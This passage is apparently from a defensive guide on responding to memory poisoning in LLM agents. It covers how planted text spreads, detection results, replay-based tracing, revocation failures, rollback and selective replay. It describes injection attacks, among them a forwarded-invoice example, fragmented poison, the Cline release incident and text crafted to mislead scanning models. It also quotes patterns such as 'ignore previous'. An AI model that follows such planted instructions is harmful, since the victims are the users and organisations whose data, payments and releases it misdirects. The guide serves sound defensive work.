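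| Payment or order | Records of the bank or supplier | A receipt may make the payment look like an established arrangement |
| Data disclosed | Outbound network logs and a list of what the session read | Stolen passwords may let the attacker change more stores directly |
| Business record changed | The application's change history | People and other agents may have acted on the false record |

Payments should come early in this check because some of them become harder to reverse. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that classifies each tool in advance as reversible or irreversible, and acknowledges that this classification fails for a refund that later settles.

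Investigators can scope disclosed data broadly, as everything the session had permission to read, or narrowly, as everything it actually read. Microsoft's (2026) playbook for investigating its AI services uses the narrower scope. According to TechInformed, investigators following it work out the blast radius from the files, emails and other resources that Copilot referred to. That is a sensible start for investigating a data leak, but it doesn't show how far the effects spread, because it misses the people who later read what the assistant wrote. The audit logs also leave out the full text of prompts and replies, which investigators have to fetch from a separate Microsoft service.

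If a message went to another organisation, the team can't search that organisation's stores, but it can tell the recipient what the message contained and when it arrived so that they can begin their own search.

### When the larger scope takes in the whole organisation

The permission-based scope can include nearly everybody. If every employee's assistant at a company reads and edits the same wiki, two rounds of the procedure may cover the entire staff. Investigators of ordinary break-ins have the same problem and call it dependency explosion, which *SherAgent* (2026) defines as one event's influence spreading across an excessive number of parts of a system. *ProGQL* (2025) attributes it to linking events mainly because one happened before the other. The permission-based procedure similarly links a session to a store merely because the session could have written there.

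An agent may have used permissions beyond those its task required. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) finds that companies often tell agents which resources are theirs without enforcing the assignment. In one incident it cites, an agent that sorted bug reports for the coding tool Cline shared credentials with the system that publishes new versions. A prompt injection into that agent led to the release of an unauthorised version of Cline, which had millions of users. A search limited to the resources needed for sorting bug reports would have left out the publishing system.

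The team can narrow the larger scope safely when it has evidence that doesn't depend on how the agent behaved:

- **Access controls that the software enforces.** If the memory service refuses to return one user's entries to another, the team can leave out the other users' sessions for that store. A user's name on each entry isn't enough. The long-term memory survey cites a case in which the software searched everyone's entries together and returned some to the wrong person. The team should test the control and check that it was in force on the dates in question.
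- **Stores that haven't changed.** If a store matches a copy from before the first exposure, it contains no new planted text. The team also needs the version history, because somebody may have added an entry and deleted it after other sessions had read it.
- **A complete log for a particular store.** A database may record every write even if the agent's own logs are poor. The team can use the log-based scope for that database and the permission-based scope for everything else.
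- **Narrower permissions for sub-agents.** *Bounded Agents* (2026) proves that if each agent can pass on only part of its own permissions, a sub-agent can't directly affect anything beyond its parent's reach. The sub-agent then adds no shared stores to the list, although the team must still check its private notes and find out who read what it wrote.

A filter that cleans text before the agent saves it is a weaker reason to exclude a store from the search. Yang, Li and colleagues tested one on their harmless entries. It reduced the share of affected runs from 57% to 6% in the Slack workspace, but only from 71% to 33% in one of the hospital databases. Relying on such a filter would be risky, and a deliberate attacker's text would probably get past it more often than the harmless entries did.

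Even a very wide scope can be manageable, because the team searches stores rather than sessions. In the hiring example, the second round added 60 sessions but no new stores. A company-wide wiki may bring a thousand sessions into scope but adds only one store to search. If the scope is still too large after every defensible exclusion, the team should keep the unsearched stores on the list and note in the incident record that they weren't searched, rather than hide the gap by leaving them out for lack of time.

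Developers can limit how far a future incident spreads by showing the model less text when it writes memories. If a fraction $p$ of the inputs is bad and each memory draws on $f$ inputs, directly or through earlier memories, the chance that a memory draws on at least one bad input is about $1-(1-p)^f$. Ameur and colleagues tested this by marking 1% of conversation turns for deletion. When the model summarised whole sessions and also saw earlier summaries, each memory drew on about 180 turns, and the deletions affected 73.0% of memories. When it saw four turns at a time and no earlier memories, they affected 3.8%.

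## Searching the stores for planted content

Once scoping has identified which stores to search, the team can start by looking for the attacker's original wording, but this finds only the copies that no software has rewritten. Rewritten copies may read like any other fact or preference, so the team needs several search methods, each of which misses different things.

### How planted text changes in storage

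Yang and colleagues, in MemoryDojo, class stored copies of an attacker's text as exact, transformed or fragmented. Take the earlier email about forwarding invoices to the attacker's address:

- An exact copy contains the email's text word for word. Software that saves whole sessions produces these.
- A transformed copy keeps the instruction in different words, such as a note that the user likes the bookkeeper to see outgoing invoices at that address.
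- A fragmented copy keeps only part of the meaning. One entry might give the attacker's address as the bookkeeper's contact details, while another says that the bookkeeper gets a copy of every invoice.

Searching for a sentence from the email would find only exact copies. Fragments are the hardest to spot because each looks harmless until the agent retrieves them together. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack that plants such fragments on purpose.

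Planted text that has been rewritten usually keeps the details the attack needs. For example, some entry has to contain the attacker's address for the invoices to reach it. The team should therefore search for the addresses, account numbers, links and names in the attacker's text before searching for its sentences.

This is less useful when the attacker only wants the agent to believe something false. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, planted plain statements in an agent's memory, including one that a user had 15 Spotify playlists when the real number was 20. To find the false entry, a reviewer would have to read every entry about playlists and already know the right number.

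The team should also search the stored records directly, because query results can leave out text that a store still holds, as Graphiti's did. Chen and colleagues likewise judge a memory only by its final contents, not by whether a tool call returned normally.

### Text patterns and injection classifiers

A pattern search looks for wording common in injections, such as "ignore previous" or "from now on". An injection classifier is a model trained on examples to label text as an injection or harmless. Both need only the text of the entries, so a team can run them on any store it can export.

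Pattern searches produce many false alarms in memory, because users' preferences are often worded as instructions. trackr.live's *Agent Memory Poisoning Survives the Session*, an unsigned practitioner's article, gives "From now on reply in metric" as a legitimate entry that such a search would flag. It gives 10% to 15% as a guess at the share of memory writes that contain this kind of phrasing. Attackers can also avoid a match by encoding the text or using lookalike characters from other alphabets.

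Karunanidhi tested several detectors on known injections, and on harmless sentences containing words that tend to set detectors off:

| Detector | Direct injections caught | Indirect injections caught | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple text patterns | 14.4% | 0% | 1.5% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 22.8% | 0% | 6.5% |
| ProtectAI DeBERTa v2 | 41.4% | 66.0% | 42.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge | 75.7% | 93.2% | 3.5% |
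| Aegis, all four stages with Haiku 4.5 | 74.1% | 83.2% | 3.5% |

Aegis, the memory system that Karunanidhi's company develops, checks each new entry's format, looks for passwords and other secrets, applies injection patterns, and then passes the entry to a model. The injection patterns caught none of the indirect injections. Before the model stage, only the secrets check caught any attacks, and it did so because many of the test attacks contained text that looked like a password.

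Karunanidhi then ran the full pipeline on 360 false memories like the one about playlists, and it rejected none of them. They made up about 1.2% of the store and cut the agent's accuracy on questions about past conversations from 85% to 30%. Karunanidhi argues that a better detector wouldn't help, because recognising a false statement requires knowledge that isn't in the text. The argument seems sound for plain false facts.

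Detectors do no better at cleaning up a poisoned store. Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, used content detectors from OWASP's Agent Memory Guard to decide which entries to remove. They scored 0.036 on PurgeBench, a recovery benchmark on which doing nothing scores zero. The detectors look for injection phrases and leaked secrets, but the planted entries were mostly plausible statements. Munirathinam created both the benchmark and a competing recovery tool, but the low score fits Karunanidhi's result.

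An entry that a detector flags is worth reading. A scan with no flags is weak evidence that a store is clean.

### Review by a person or a model

People can check an entry against facts a detector doesn't have. For an entry in a user's memory, the most useful reviewer is often that user, who knows, for example, whether they asked for invoices to go to a particular address. For a shared document, the most useful reviewer may be the owner of the business process. The reviewer should see the entry next to the conversation it came from and check whether anything the user said supports it.

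The main drawback of reading the entries by hand is time. At a minute per entry, 1,500 entries take 25 hours, so teams will want a model to do some of the reading.

Pan and colleagues tested how well Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 could pick out memories that would lead an agent astray. They gave each model the memories the agent had retrieved, its task and what it had done so far. Claude Opus 5 with worked examples in its prompt did best. When the agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna and the threshold was set to flag 10% of the harmless memories, Claude Opus 5 found 53% and 56% of the harmful ones on two benchmarks, and 40% on a third, by Dash and colleagues, which covers more kinds of attack.

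A strong model can therefore miss about half of the harmful entries while flagging one harmless entry in ten. One reason is that how suspicious an entry looks is a poor guide to what it does. Pan and colleagues describe an airline-booking agent that retrieved two memories, an odd-looking one that was harmless and a routine-looking one that contained the attacker's payment address. Only neutralising the routine-looking memory stopped the theft.

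Context helps a model reviewer as well as a human one. When Pan and colleagues removed the record of the agent's earlier steps from the input to a detector they had trained, its score on a standard measure of detection fell by between 23% and 41%. A team that uses a model as a reviewer should give it the request and the agent's steps when they are available.

The team should also use the software's records to tell the model where each entry came from, because models can't reliably identify the source on their own.

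### What happens when a team scans everything

When planted documents are rare, even a very accurate scanner flags mostly clean ones. Suppose a company's index holds 100,000 documents, 20 of them poisoned, and the scanner wrongly flags 2.7% of clean documents and misses 3.2% of poisoned ones. It would flag about 2,700 clean documents and 19 poisoned ones.

- It flags $99{,}980 \times 0.027 \approx 2{,}700$ clean documents.
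- It flags $20 \times 0.968 \approx 19$ poisoned ones.

Only about 0.7% of the flags are right. At two minutes each, checking them all would take about 90 hours. In general, if a fraction $\pi$ of the documents is poisoned, the scanner catches a fraction $r$ of those, and it flags a fraction $f$ of clean ones, the share of correct flags is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

When $\pi$ is tiny, the clean documents dominate the bottom of the fraction, and small improvements to $r$ make almost no difference.

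Even a low miss rate can also add up across documents. If misses are independent, the chance that the scanner misses at least one of the 20 poisoned documents is $1 - 0.968^{20}$, or about 48%. But the scanner is likely to catch or miss copies of the same text together, so a real scan might well find all 20 or none.

The two error rates are only illustrative, and they make the scanner look more accurate than it would be. They are the worst results that Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported for a tool called RAGForensics in the main tests of *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. RAGForensics examines texts retrieved for an answer already known to be wrong, which is much easier than judging a whole collection without that clue.

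Leong measured a similar problem in a search of agents' activity logs. An agent following a planted instruction to leak data often retrieves a memory and then sends a message, but so does an agent doing ordinary work. A rule based on this sequence flagged between 24.7% and 57.6% of harmless sessions, depending on the model. If 1% of sessions were attacks, at most 3.85% of the flagged sessions would be attacks.

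### Filtering by provenance and time

The team can improve these odds by filtering out clean documents before it scans. A provenance filter keeps only entries from an in-scope session or background job, and a time filter keeps only those created or changed since the first exposure. Both filters depend on records the software made when it wrote the entries.

Suppose that these filters reduce the 100,000 documents to 1,500, and that all 20 poisoned documents are among them:

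| | Whole index | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Documents scanned | 100,000 | 1,500 |
| Clean documents flagged | About 2,700 | About 40 |
| Poisoned documents flagged | About 19 | About 19 |
| Share of flags that are right | 0.7% | 33% |
| Time to check the flags | 90 hours | 2 hours |

One flag in three is now right, although the scanner is no better than before. However, the filter can drop poisoned documents. If 5 of the 20 have missing or wrong records and are filtered out, the scan will probably find 14 or 15 of the remaining 15, and the flags will look just as convincing.

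If the team has a copy of the store from before the exposure, it can compare that copy with the current store without relying on provenance labels. Yang and colleagues identified planted entries by comparing memory before and after the injected session. They included older entries that the session had modified, which a filter on creation dates would miss. The comparison is less helpful when a background job has since rewritten every summary, because nearly everything will have changed.

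Filtering on a label such as "came from a web page" is riskier than filtering by session. In the invoice example, the agent's second note recorded the agent's own action, so it wouldn't carry the label. Prompts hidden in "Summarize with AI" links arrive as the user's own input. Karunanidhi also cites work by Louck showing that an attacker can make untrusted text look trusted by having the agent summarise it or a trusted tool repeat it. The team should use such labels to decide what to read first, but keep every entry from the affected sessions on the list.

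An untrusted-source label doesn't prove that an entry was planted, either. Karunanidhi built a test memory in which about 19% of the content was harmless text from untrusted sources and 1.2% was poison, so only about 6% of the untrusted entries were poisoned. In another test, which involved no attack, the correct answers came from untrusted sources. A ranking rule that pushed all untrusted entries out of the results cut the agent's accuracy from 86% to 4%.

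### Tracing back from a bad output

The search is much easier when the team has a known bad output, because they can ask whether an entry pushed the agent towards that output, even if the entry looks innocent.

RAGForensics does this for systems that answer questions from a document collection. It starts with a user's question and the wrong answer they reported:

1. The system's own retriever fetches the five texts most relevant to the question.
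2. A model judges whether each text encourages the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is true.
3. The tool removes the texts that the model blames and retrieves again.
4. It stops once it has found enough clean texts to fill the five places.

Zhang and colleagues tested it on three sets of questions and three kinds of attack, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. It missed no more than 3.2% of the poisoned texts in any combination. GPT-4o-mini is far weaker than the reviewers Pan and colleagues tested, so it probably did better because it was told which answer was wrong. But the two studies also used different attacks, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret.

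After the removals, the team can ask the system the question again. If the answer is still wrong in the same way, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model's own mistaken knowledge caused it, but the search may also have missed something. The tool works only for attacks that aim at a specific answer, because random errors don't give the judge enough to look for.

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's attention weights instead of a judge to find the passages that contributed most to an output. The model computes these weights as it writes, and they measure how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. *AttnTrace* adds up the weights in each passage, counting only the most heavily weighted tokens because the rest are mostly noise. It also repeats the calculation on random subsets of the passages, since several copies of an attack would otherwise divide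 the attention between them.

On the HotpotQA question set, AttnTrace had a precision and recall of 0.95, compared with 0.80 for the earlier method TracLLM, and took about 10 seconds per output instead of more than 100. By default, the tests asked for the top five passages when the attacker had planted five, but a responder won't know how many were planted. The method also requires access to the model's weights. For a closed model, Wang and colleagues suggest running the same text through an open model, which may respond to the attack differently.

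Both methods trace an output only to the texts the model received. If the text responsible is a summary, the team still needs provenance records to find the summary's sources.

#### MemAudit's two signals

*MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to an agent's memory, combining a test of what each entry caused with a test of how well it fits with the rest of the store.

The causal test works by replay:

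1. The team collects harmful events. Each consists of a request $q^*$, the bad output $y^*$ and the entries that the agent retrieved.
2. For one retrieved entry $m_i$, it makes a copy of the memory $M$ without that entry and runs the request again.
3. It scores the harm $h$ in both outputs, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, and subtracts:

$$\text{influence}(m_i) = h(q^*, y^*) - h(q^*, y_{-i}),$$

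where $y_{-i}$ is the output without the entry. A score of 1 means that the harm disappeared when the entry did.

4. It repeats this for every retrieved entry and adds up each entry's scores across the events.

The consistency test covers the whole store. The software links each entry to others on similar subjects, and a small language model estimates how far each linked pair contradicts each other. An entry's anomaly score is the sum of these contradictions, with closer neighbours counting for more:

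$$\text{anomaly}(m_i) = \sum_{m_j \in N(m_i)} w(m_i, m_j)\,\text{sim}(m_i, m_j).$$

Here $N(m_i)$ is the set of neighbours, $w$ measures contradiction and $\text{sim}$ measures similarity. If nine entries restrict invoices to clients and a tenth adds another recipient, the tenth gets a high score.

MemAudit puts both scores on the same scale and combines them, weighting influence at 0.6 and anomaly at 0.4. It then removes the entries that rank highest.

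Tan and colleagues tested it on a question-answering agent and a shopping agent, using one published attack. With GPT-4o, removing the top-ranked entries cut the attack's success rate as follows:

| | Before | Influence only | Anomaly only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 70.0% | 32.0% | 46.0% | 0% |
| Shopping | 83.3% | 48.3% | 47.2% | 0% |

Deleting the same number of entries at random did not help. But the result depends heavily on the weight given to influence. With a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.6, the attack on the question-answering agent still succeeded 34% of the time, and with 0.8 it succeeded 29% of the time. A team in the middle of an incident has no labelled test set for finding the best weight.

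The method also breaks down when there is a lot of planted text. It stopped the attack on GPT-4o completely when 20% of the question-answering agent's memory was poisoned, but at 25% the attack still succeeded 60% of the time after the clean-up. Tan and colleagues think the planted entries support one another at that point, so removing one changes little and none looks out of place.

This could happen in a store with very few planted entries if they all concern the same subject. In the invoice example, memory holds two notes that point to the attacker's address. If either note alone can misdirect an invoice, removing either one leaves the other to cause the harm, so both get an influence score of zero. A responder can avoid this by removing all the suspect entries together, confirming that the harm stops, and putting them back one at a time.

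Replaying an incident requires a log of what the agent retrieved, or at least a way to repeat the retrieval. It also requires a test copy with simulated tools, or the replay may send another invoice to the attacker.

#### Later methods

A single replay can be misleading because the agent may behave differently by chance. Pan and colleagues run each comparison three times from the same saved state and take the majority result. They also have a model rewrite the suspect memory to remove the harmful part and keep the legitimate facts, instead of deleting the whole entry. They then check whether the agent's next action changed, whether the attack or a policy violation disappeared, and whether the agent completed a task it had previously failed.

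Replays are too slow to run while users wait, so DriftGuard uses their results to train a smaller model that scores memories without a replay. At the same 10% false-alarm rate as the reviewers above, this model found between 55% and 73% of harmful memories across the three benchmarks. That is more than any of the large models found, but it still leaves many undetected. Training the model is also a lot of work for one incident, because a team needs replays from attacks on its own kind of agent. The method makes more sense for an organisation that runs many similar agents.

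Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, propose a method called DREAM that does not need a bad output to start from. A searchable memory represents each entry as a list of numbers, called an embedding. DREAM adds a little random noise to every embedding and flags entries that are unusually unstable. It then gradually reduces the influence of the flagged entries. In one of the tests, the full method reduced the success rate of attacks that used an optimised trigger phrase by over 95%.

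The method seems less suited to planted text that the agent has written up as a normal note, because the note's embedding may not be unusual. Liu and colleagues also calculate their score by adding three measures, but one is a fixed function of another, so it can't provide independent evidence.

### Protecting the model that does the scanning

A model that scans for planted text has to read it, and can therefore be manipulated by it. Wang and colleagues note that when a system asks a model to cite the sources of its answer, an injected instruction can make it cite the wrong ones. trackr.live notes that planted text can also manipulate classifiers that screen new memories.

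Zhang and colleagues tried a simple version of this attack on RAGForensics. They added a sentence to each poisoned text claiming that it would lead to the correct answer, and the judge still missed at most 2.3%. This is encouraging, but a single stock sentence is a mild test. Labelling the entry as untrusted data may help, though Ye and colleagues' work on role confusion suggests that a model won't always treat it that way.

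It is safer to assume that some planted text will influence the scanner, and to limit the consequences:

- Give the scanning model a read-only copy of the entries, with no tools, network access or memory. The compromised agent shouldn't do the scanning.
- Decode the text and reveal hidden characters first, so that people and software see what the model sees.
- Judge each entry in a fresh context window. A planted entry can then affect only its own verdict. Fragments need a separate pass that groups entries by subject.
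- Accept only a fixed set of labels, and have ordinary software match each label to its entry. An unexpected reply should go to a person.
- Mix in some harmless entries and some test entries that imitate the planted text. This gives the team error rates for its own store, and a sudden run of missed test entries suggests that something is wrong with the scanner.
- Have a person read a random sample of the entries that the model passed.

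The scanner's reports can also spread the attacker's text. RAGForensics has its judge explain each decision, which may improve accuracy, but the explanation can repeat that text. If the team pastes the explanation into a ticket that other agents summarise, they have copied the attacker's text into a new store. Explanations and quoted entries belong in a restricted log that no agent reads.

### A recommended order of search

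The team should start with the methods that are cheap and rarely wrong, and use their results to guide the slower ones:

1. Search every store in scope for fixed details from the attacker's text, such as addresses, links and names, and then for distinctive phrases. This takes minutes and produces few false alarms.
2. Compare each store with a copy from before the first exposure. Where no copy exists, filter by session and time.
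3. Read the remaining entries, starting with stores that load by default. If there are too many for people to read, have a model rank them.
4. Trace back from any known bad output. This can begin alongside step 2 if the team has the staff. If the trace leads to an entry that the filter excluded, the filter is wrong and the team needs to correct it.
5. Use each confirmed entry to extend the search. Its new wording provides more search terms, and the session that wrote it may have written others. Go back to step 1 until a round finds nothing new.
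6. Scan the excluded entries with a classifier or model if time allows, and check the highest-ranked results first.

In the hiring example, searching for the staffing agency's name would find the note in the recruiter's memory. It would miss a line in the hiring team's wiki saying that "pre-vetted" applicants can skip their checks, because the line doesn't name the agency. Comparing the wiki with its February version would reveal the line, and the next round of searches would include "pre-vetted".

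## Removing planted content and everything derived from it

After the search, the team has a list of the planted entries and, where the records allow it, the entries made from them. The best repair is usually selective replay, which withdraws all of these entries and re-runs the affected writes without the attacker's text. This depends on good provenance records, and a team without them will usually have to restore a copy of the store from before the first exposure.

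| Method | What it removes | Useful content lost | Cost | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the agent to disregard the content | Nothing | None | One message | As a stopgap while the team prepares a repair |
| Deleting the entry | That entry | Anything useful in the same entry | Seconds | When the records show no copies or descendants |
| Wiping the store | Everything in that store | Everything in that store | Little work for the team, but users and agents must start again | Caches, and memories with little of value in them |
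| Rollback | Everything written since the copy | Legitimate writes since the copy, unless the team re-runs them | Rises with the age of the copy | When a clean copy exists and provenance is incomplete |
| Selective replay | The bad input's recorded descendants | Little, if the writes re-run cleanly | Few model calls, but detailed logging before the incident | When provenance is complete |

Before removing planted content, the team should block the email, page or file that carried the injection. Otherwise the next agent to read it may save the same text again.

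### Telling the agent to disregard the content

A user who notices odd behaviour often just tells the agent to stop. *From Storage to Steering* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this works. The researchers gave agents pairs of tools that did the same job, one labelled safe and the other risky, and planted a stored preference for the risky one. Once the agent had used the risky tool, the user said they wanted the safe tools. The researchers then set further ordinary tasks in the same session.

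The agents relapsed in 100% of trials with GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and with tools from two development frameworks, LangChain and LlamaIndex. Agents with a harmless stored preference, or no stored preference, never used the risky tool.

The correction fails because it changes only the conversation. The planted preference is still in memory, and the software retrieves it for the next task. A new session wouldn't contain the correction.

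The 100% figure probably overstates the problem for current agents. The models date from 2025, and the system prompt told them to follow stored preferences. The correction also never mentioned the stored preference or asked the agent to change it. An agent that responded by overwriting the entry might not relapse, but the change to the store would be the reason.

A permanent rule in the system prompt is stronger than a passing remark. In another test, Xu and colleagues kept the developer's rules and the user's preferences in separate indexes, and told the agent to ignore any preference that conflicted with a rule. Without this defence, the planted preference had worked in at least 97% of trials. With it, the results varied widely:

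| | GPT-5 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain tools | 8.3% | 2.8% | 63.9% |
| LlamaIndex tools | 5.6% | 58.3% | 100% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rule almost every time with one set of tools and less than half the time with the other. A team can't know in advance how often its own agent will follow such a rule, so the rule is useful only as a temporary measure until the planted entry is removed.

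### Marking the entry as revoked

Some memory systems keep an outdated entry and mark it as no longer valid. This preserves a history for auditors, but a responder could easily mistake the marking for deletion. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (September 2026), Shen, Toyoda and Leung tested whether the memory systems Graphiti, Zep, Mem0, LangMem and Cognee stop returning an entry after it is revoked.

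Each of the nine scenarios had an old record that permitted something harmful and a newer policy that prohibited it. In one, the old policy let a single reviewer approve a software release. The researchers loaded the two records by either indirect or direct insertion. With indirect insertion, they supplied ordinary text saying that the new policy replaced the old one, and the software had to work out the revocation. With direct insertion, they wrote the records in the system's own format and marked the old one as revoked.

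None of the five systems enforced revocation under indirect insertion. Mem0, LangMem and Cognee stored both policies and recorded no revocation in any of the nine scenarios. Graphiti recorded revocation in four scenarios but still returned revoked records by default. Zep recorded it in six, but its query results don't show an entry's status, so an application can't filter out revoked entries.

Direct insertion let researchers measure what agents do with a revoked record. Agents took the unsafe action in 44.2% of trials on Graphiti and 42.1% on Mem0. The Mem0 figure applies only with its filter for expired entries off, since by default Mem0 withheld the old policy. LangMem and Cognee had deleted the old policy.

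The old policy ranked above its replacement in every scenario on both exposed systems. Shen and colleagues think this is because old policies tended to be worded more absolutely, which matched the queries better. Planted instructions are often blunt too, so a correction saved alongside one may rank below it.

Most of these records were an organisation's own old rules rather than an attacker's text, and the results depended heavily on the scenario. Agents took the unsafe action in 81.0% of trials when nothing in the system prompt opposed it, and in 12.9% of trials in a different set of scenarios where the prompt prohibited it.

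Shen and colleagues also told the agents to disregard superseded facts. This reduced the rate of unsafe actions only from 43.1% to 37.2% across the two systems, because the retrieved text didn't show which policy was out of date. Filtering out revoked entries before the agents saw them reduced the rate to zero in 1,620 trials.

One guard for systems without a usable filter looks for contradictory entries and withholds the older one. In its developers' tests, it cut unsafe actions on Zep only from 364 to 315 in 810 trials, and on some systems it also withheld current policies. A team that marks an entry as revoked should therefore run an ordinary query on the same subject. If the entry comes back, the team needs to turn on a filter or delete the entry.

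### Deleting the entry

Deleting a planted entry can work when it is the only one. *MemPoison* tested this on cases where a known planted entry had already changed the agent's answer. Deleting the entry and repeating the retrieval restored a clean answer in more than 90% of them. This is good evidence that the entry caused the behaviour, but an incident team may also have to remove copies that other sessions have made.

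Deleting planted content may achieve nothing if the agent has already derived other content from it. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) tested agents that had already used a stored record in their current work. Deleting the record gave the same results as leaving it in place, because the information survived in the agents' answers, summaries, plans and caches.

In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem using invented secrets. They let an agent see a secret and derive other text from it, then deleted the original record. A single query still recovered the secret in about two thirds of cases. The query never recovered it from a matched agent that had not seen the secret, so guessing can't explain the result. The main test used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model.

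Also deleting the recorded descendants stopped the recovery in every setting where it had occurred. Saleh and colleagues also tried a filter that blocked any new entry containing the exact secret. It kept the secret from re-entering memory but couldn't remove existing copies. A similar filter on an attacker's address would be a sensible addition to a repair, but it wouldn't be enough on its own.

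The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) divides what deletion leaves behind into three kinds. Content residue is text that someone can still read, such as the second note in the earlier invoice example. Behavioural residue, such as a saved plan to copy the attacker on the next invoice, still affects decisions. Derivational residue, such as a summary that gives the attacker's address and the usual invoice procedure, lets the agent reconstruct the deleted content.

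A delete command may also remove fewer or more entries than the team expects. Munirathinam tested a common set of memory commands on five storage systems. Cognee's public interface didn't provide the record identifiers needed to delete individual entries, so those deletions had no effect. On Mem0, Letta and Cognee, a command to expire old entries matched the entire store if its conditions were blank. The team should preview what a command will match, then read the store directly to confirm the result.

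### Removing too much

Some teams will ask the agent to clean up its own memory, since it already has the tools to do so. Chen and colleagues tested this in the repair stage of MemSecBench. They used the same neutral request in every case, without identifying the malicious memory. They counted a repair as successful only if the final store no longer held the malicious content and still held every legitimate memory the case required.

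| Outcome | Share of poisoned cases |
|---|---|
| Malicious content removed or neutralised | 86.3% |
| All required legitimate memories kept | 62.5% |
| Both | 56.1% |

In 30.2% of cases, the agent removed the malicious content but also lost something legitimate. A responder who checked only for the attacker's text would have passed all of these repairs.

Success rates ranged from 21% to 93% across the 24 configurations. With GPT-5.5 and the A-MEM memory system, the agent repaired 93.3% of cases under the OpenClaw framework but only 24.0% under Hermes. Neither the model nor the memory system explains that difference, so a team would need to test its own combination on a copy before relying on the agent. Telling the agent exactly which entry to remove would probably help, but it might still alter other entries.

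Munirathinam's PurgeBench is a benchmark that also penalises repairs for losing useful content. It plants 30 malicious entries in a store, runs a clean-up procedure and calculates a score called Recovery-Completeness:

$$RC = \frac{2 \times ER \times UR}{ER + UR} \times RR.$$

$ER$ measures how much planted content the procedure removed, $UR$ measures how much usefulness the store retained, and $RR$ measures how well the store resists the content's return. The fraction is the harmonic mean of $ER$ and $UR$, which is low if either is low. Doing nothing scores zero because $ER$ is zero, as does wiping the store, because $UR$ is zero. A procedure with $ER = 0.8$, $UR = 0.9$ and $RR = 0.9$ scores about 0.76.

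The best of the seven procedures scored 0.64. It deleted every entry whose provenance field named an untrusted source. This removed four of the five kinds of planted content:

- direct instructions
- laundered text, which no longer looks as though it came from the attacker
- dormant entries that wait for a trigger
- altered procedures

It failed on entangled entries, in which a malicious instruction sits inside a legitimate memory from a trusted source. No automatic method short of wiping the store removed any of these. Deleting such an entry would also destroy the legitimate fact, so Munirathinam's recovery tool hides suspected ones until a person reviews them. The reviewer can then write a clean version from the original conversation. Liu and colleagues also cite this entanglement as a reason selective forgetting is difficult.

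The 0.64 score comes from a developer's own test and depends on correct source labels. As with searching, selecting entries by session is usually safer than selecting them by a label such as "web page".

Wiping is still the right choice for some stores. A cache can refill itself from clean sources, so repairing its entries one at a time is rarely worth the effort. Wiping also suits a new agent's memory, or one that users can recreate in a few minutes, but it is a poor choice for a project record that took months to build.

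### Rolling back to an earlier copy

Rolling a store back to a copy made before the attack removes planted content that the search missed. The team doesn't have to recognise every rewritten version of that content, so rollback is the safest choice when provenance records are poor. However, the team loses any legitimate work done since the copy was made, unless they can re-run it.

The copy must predate the first exposure, which was on 3 March in the hiring example. If the company makes a copy every night, the copy from 2 March is the latest one that should be clean. The copy from 23 March, the night before somebody noticed the problem, contains the planted note, although restoring it would lose only a day of work. The team should still search the 2 March copy for the attacker's details, in case another agent read the CV earlier.

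The team should also choose recovery points for all the affected stores together. Restoring only the recruiter's memories leaves the planted line in the hiring team's wiki, where the agent may later retrieve it and save it to memory again.

A rollback can also undo legitimate deletions. If a user asked the company to erase their details on 10 March, the copy from 2 March still contains them. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* therefore defines a correct rollback at time $t$ to a recovery point $t_0$ as

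$$L(\text{rollback}(M_t, t_0)) = P_t(L(M_{t_0})).$$

Here $L(M)$ is the memory that agents can use, including the indexes and caches needed to serve it, and $P_t$ applies today's deletion and access rules to the old copy. Before an agent reads the restored store, the team should repeat any deletions and permission changes made since the copy was taken. The restore doesn't rewind the audit history, so investigators keep their record of the attack.

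Sometimes every available copy contains the planted text. A company that keeps copies for 14 days would have nothing from before 3 March by the time it discovered the attack. The team could restore the oldest copy in isolation, remove every planted entry it can find and treat the cleaned store as still carrying some risk. It could also rebuild memory from the original conversations and documents, leaving out the CV. If neither is practical and the agent can take consequential actions, wiping the memory is probably better than trusting it.

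After the repair, the team should mark every copy from the affected period as unsafe to restore. It can keep one for evidence under restricted access. The ordinary backup system shouldn't be able to restore from that copy automatically, or recovery from an unrelated disk failure in June could bring back the note from March. Version histories with a "restore" button and laptops that were offline during the clean-up carry the same risk. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* warns that evidence from a controlled prototype doesn't establish lasting deletion when separate copies reconnect later.

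### Selective replay

Selective replay keeps more legitimate work by repairing only the part of the store that the attack affected. In the 2026 preprint *Selective Revocation and Replay*, Uyar built and tested a version for an agent that searches and reads local files. The software recorded the inputs, or parents, of every saved entry in a provenance graph, with arrows from each input to the entries made from it.

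Once someone has identified the bad input, the repair works as follows:

1. The software follows the arrows from the bad input to all its descendants, including entries made from other entries.
2. It withdraws all of these from use, whether or not they look malicious.
3. It finds the writes that produced them and removes the bad input and the withdrawn entries from each write's inputs.
4. It re-runs those writes in order. If a write needs an earlier entry that the software has already rebuilt, it uses the clean version.
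5. If it can't construct clean inputs for a write, it falls back to rollback. It restores an earlier checkpoint and replays everything after it.

Let $R$ be the set of bad inputs, $D(R)$ their descendants and $\text{in}(e)$ the original inputs to write $e$. The inputs to the re-run are

$$\text{in}'(e) = \bigl(\text{in}(e) \setminus (R \cup D(R))\bigr) \cup C(e),$$

where $C(e)$ contains any clean replacements for withdrawn entries.

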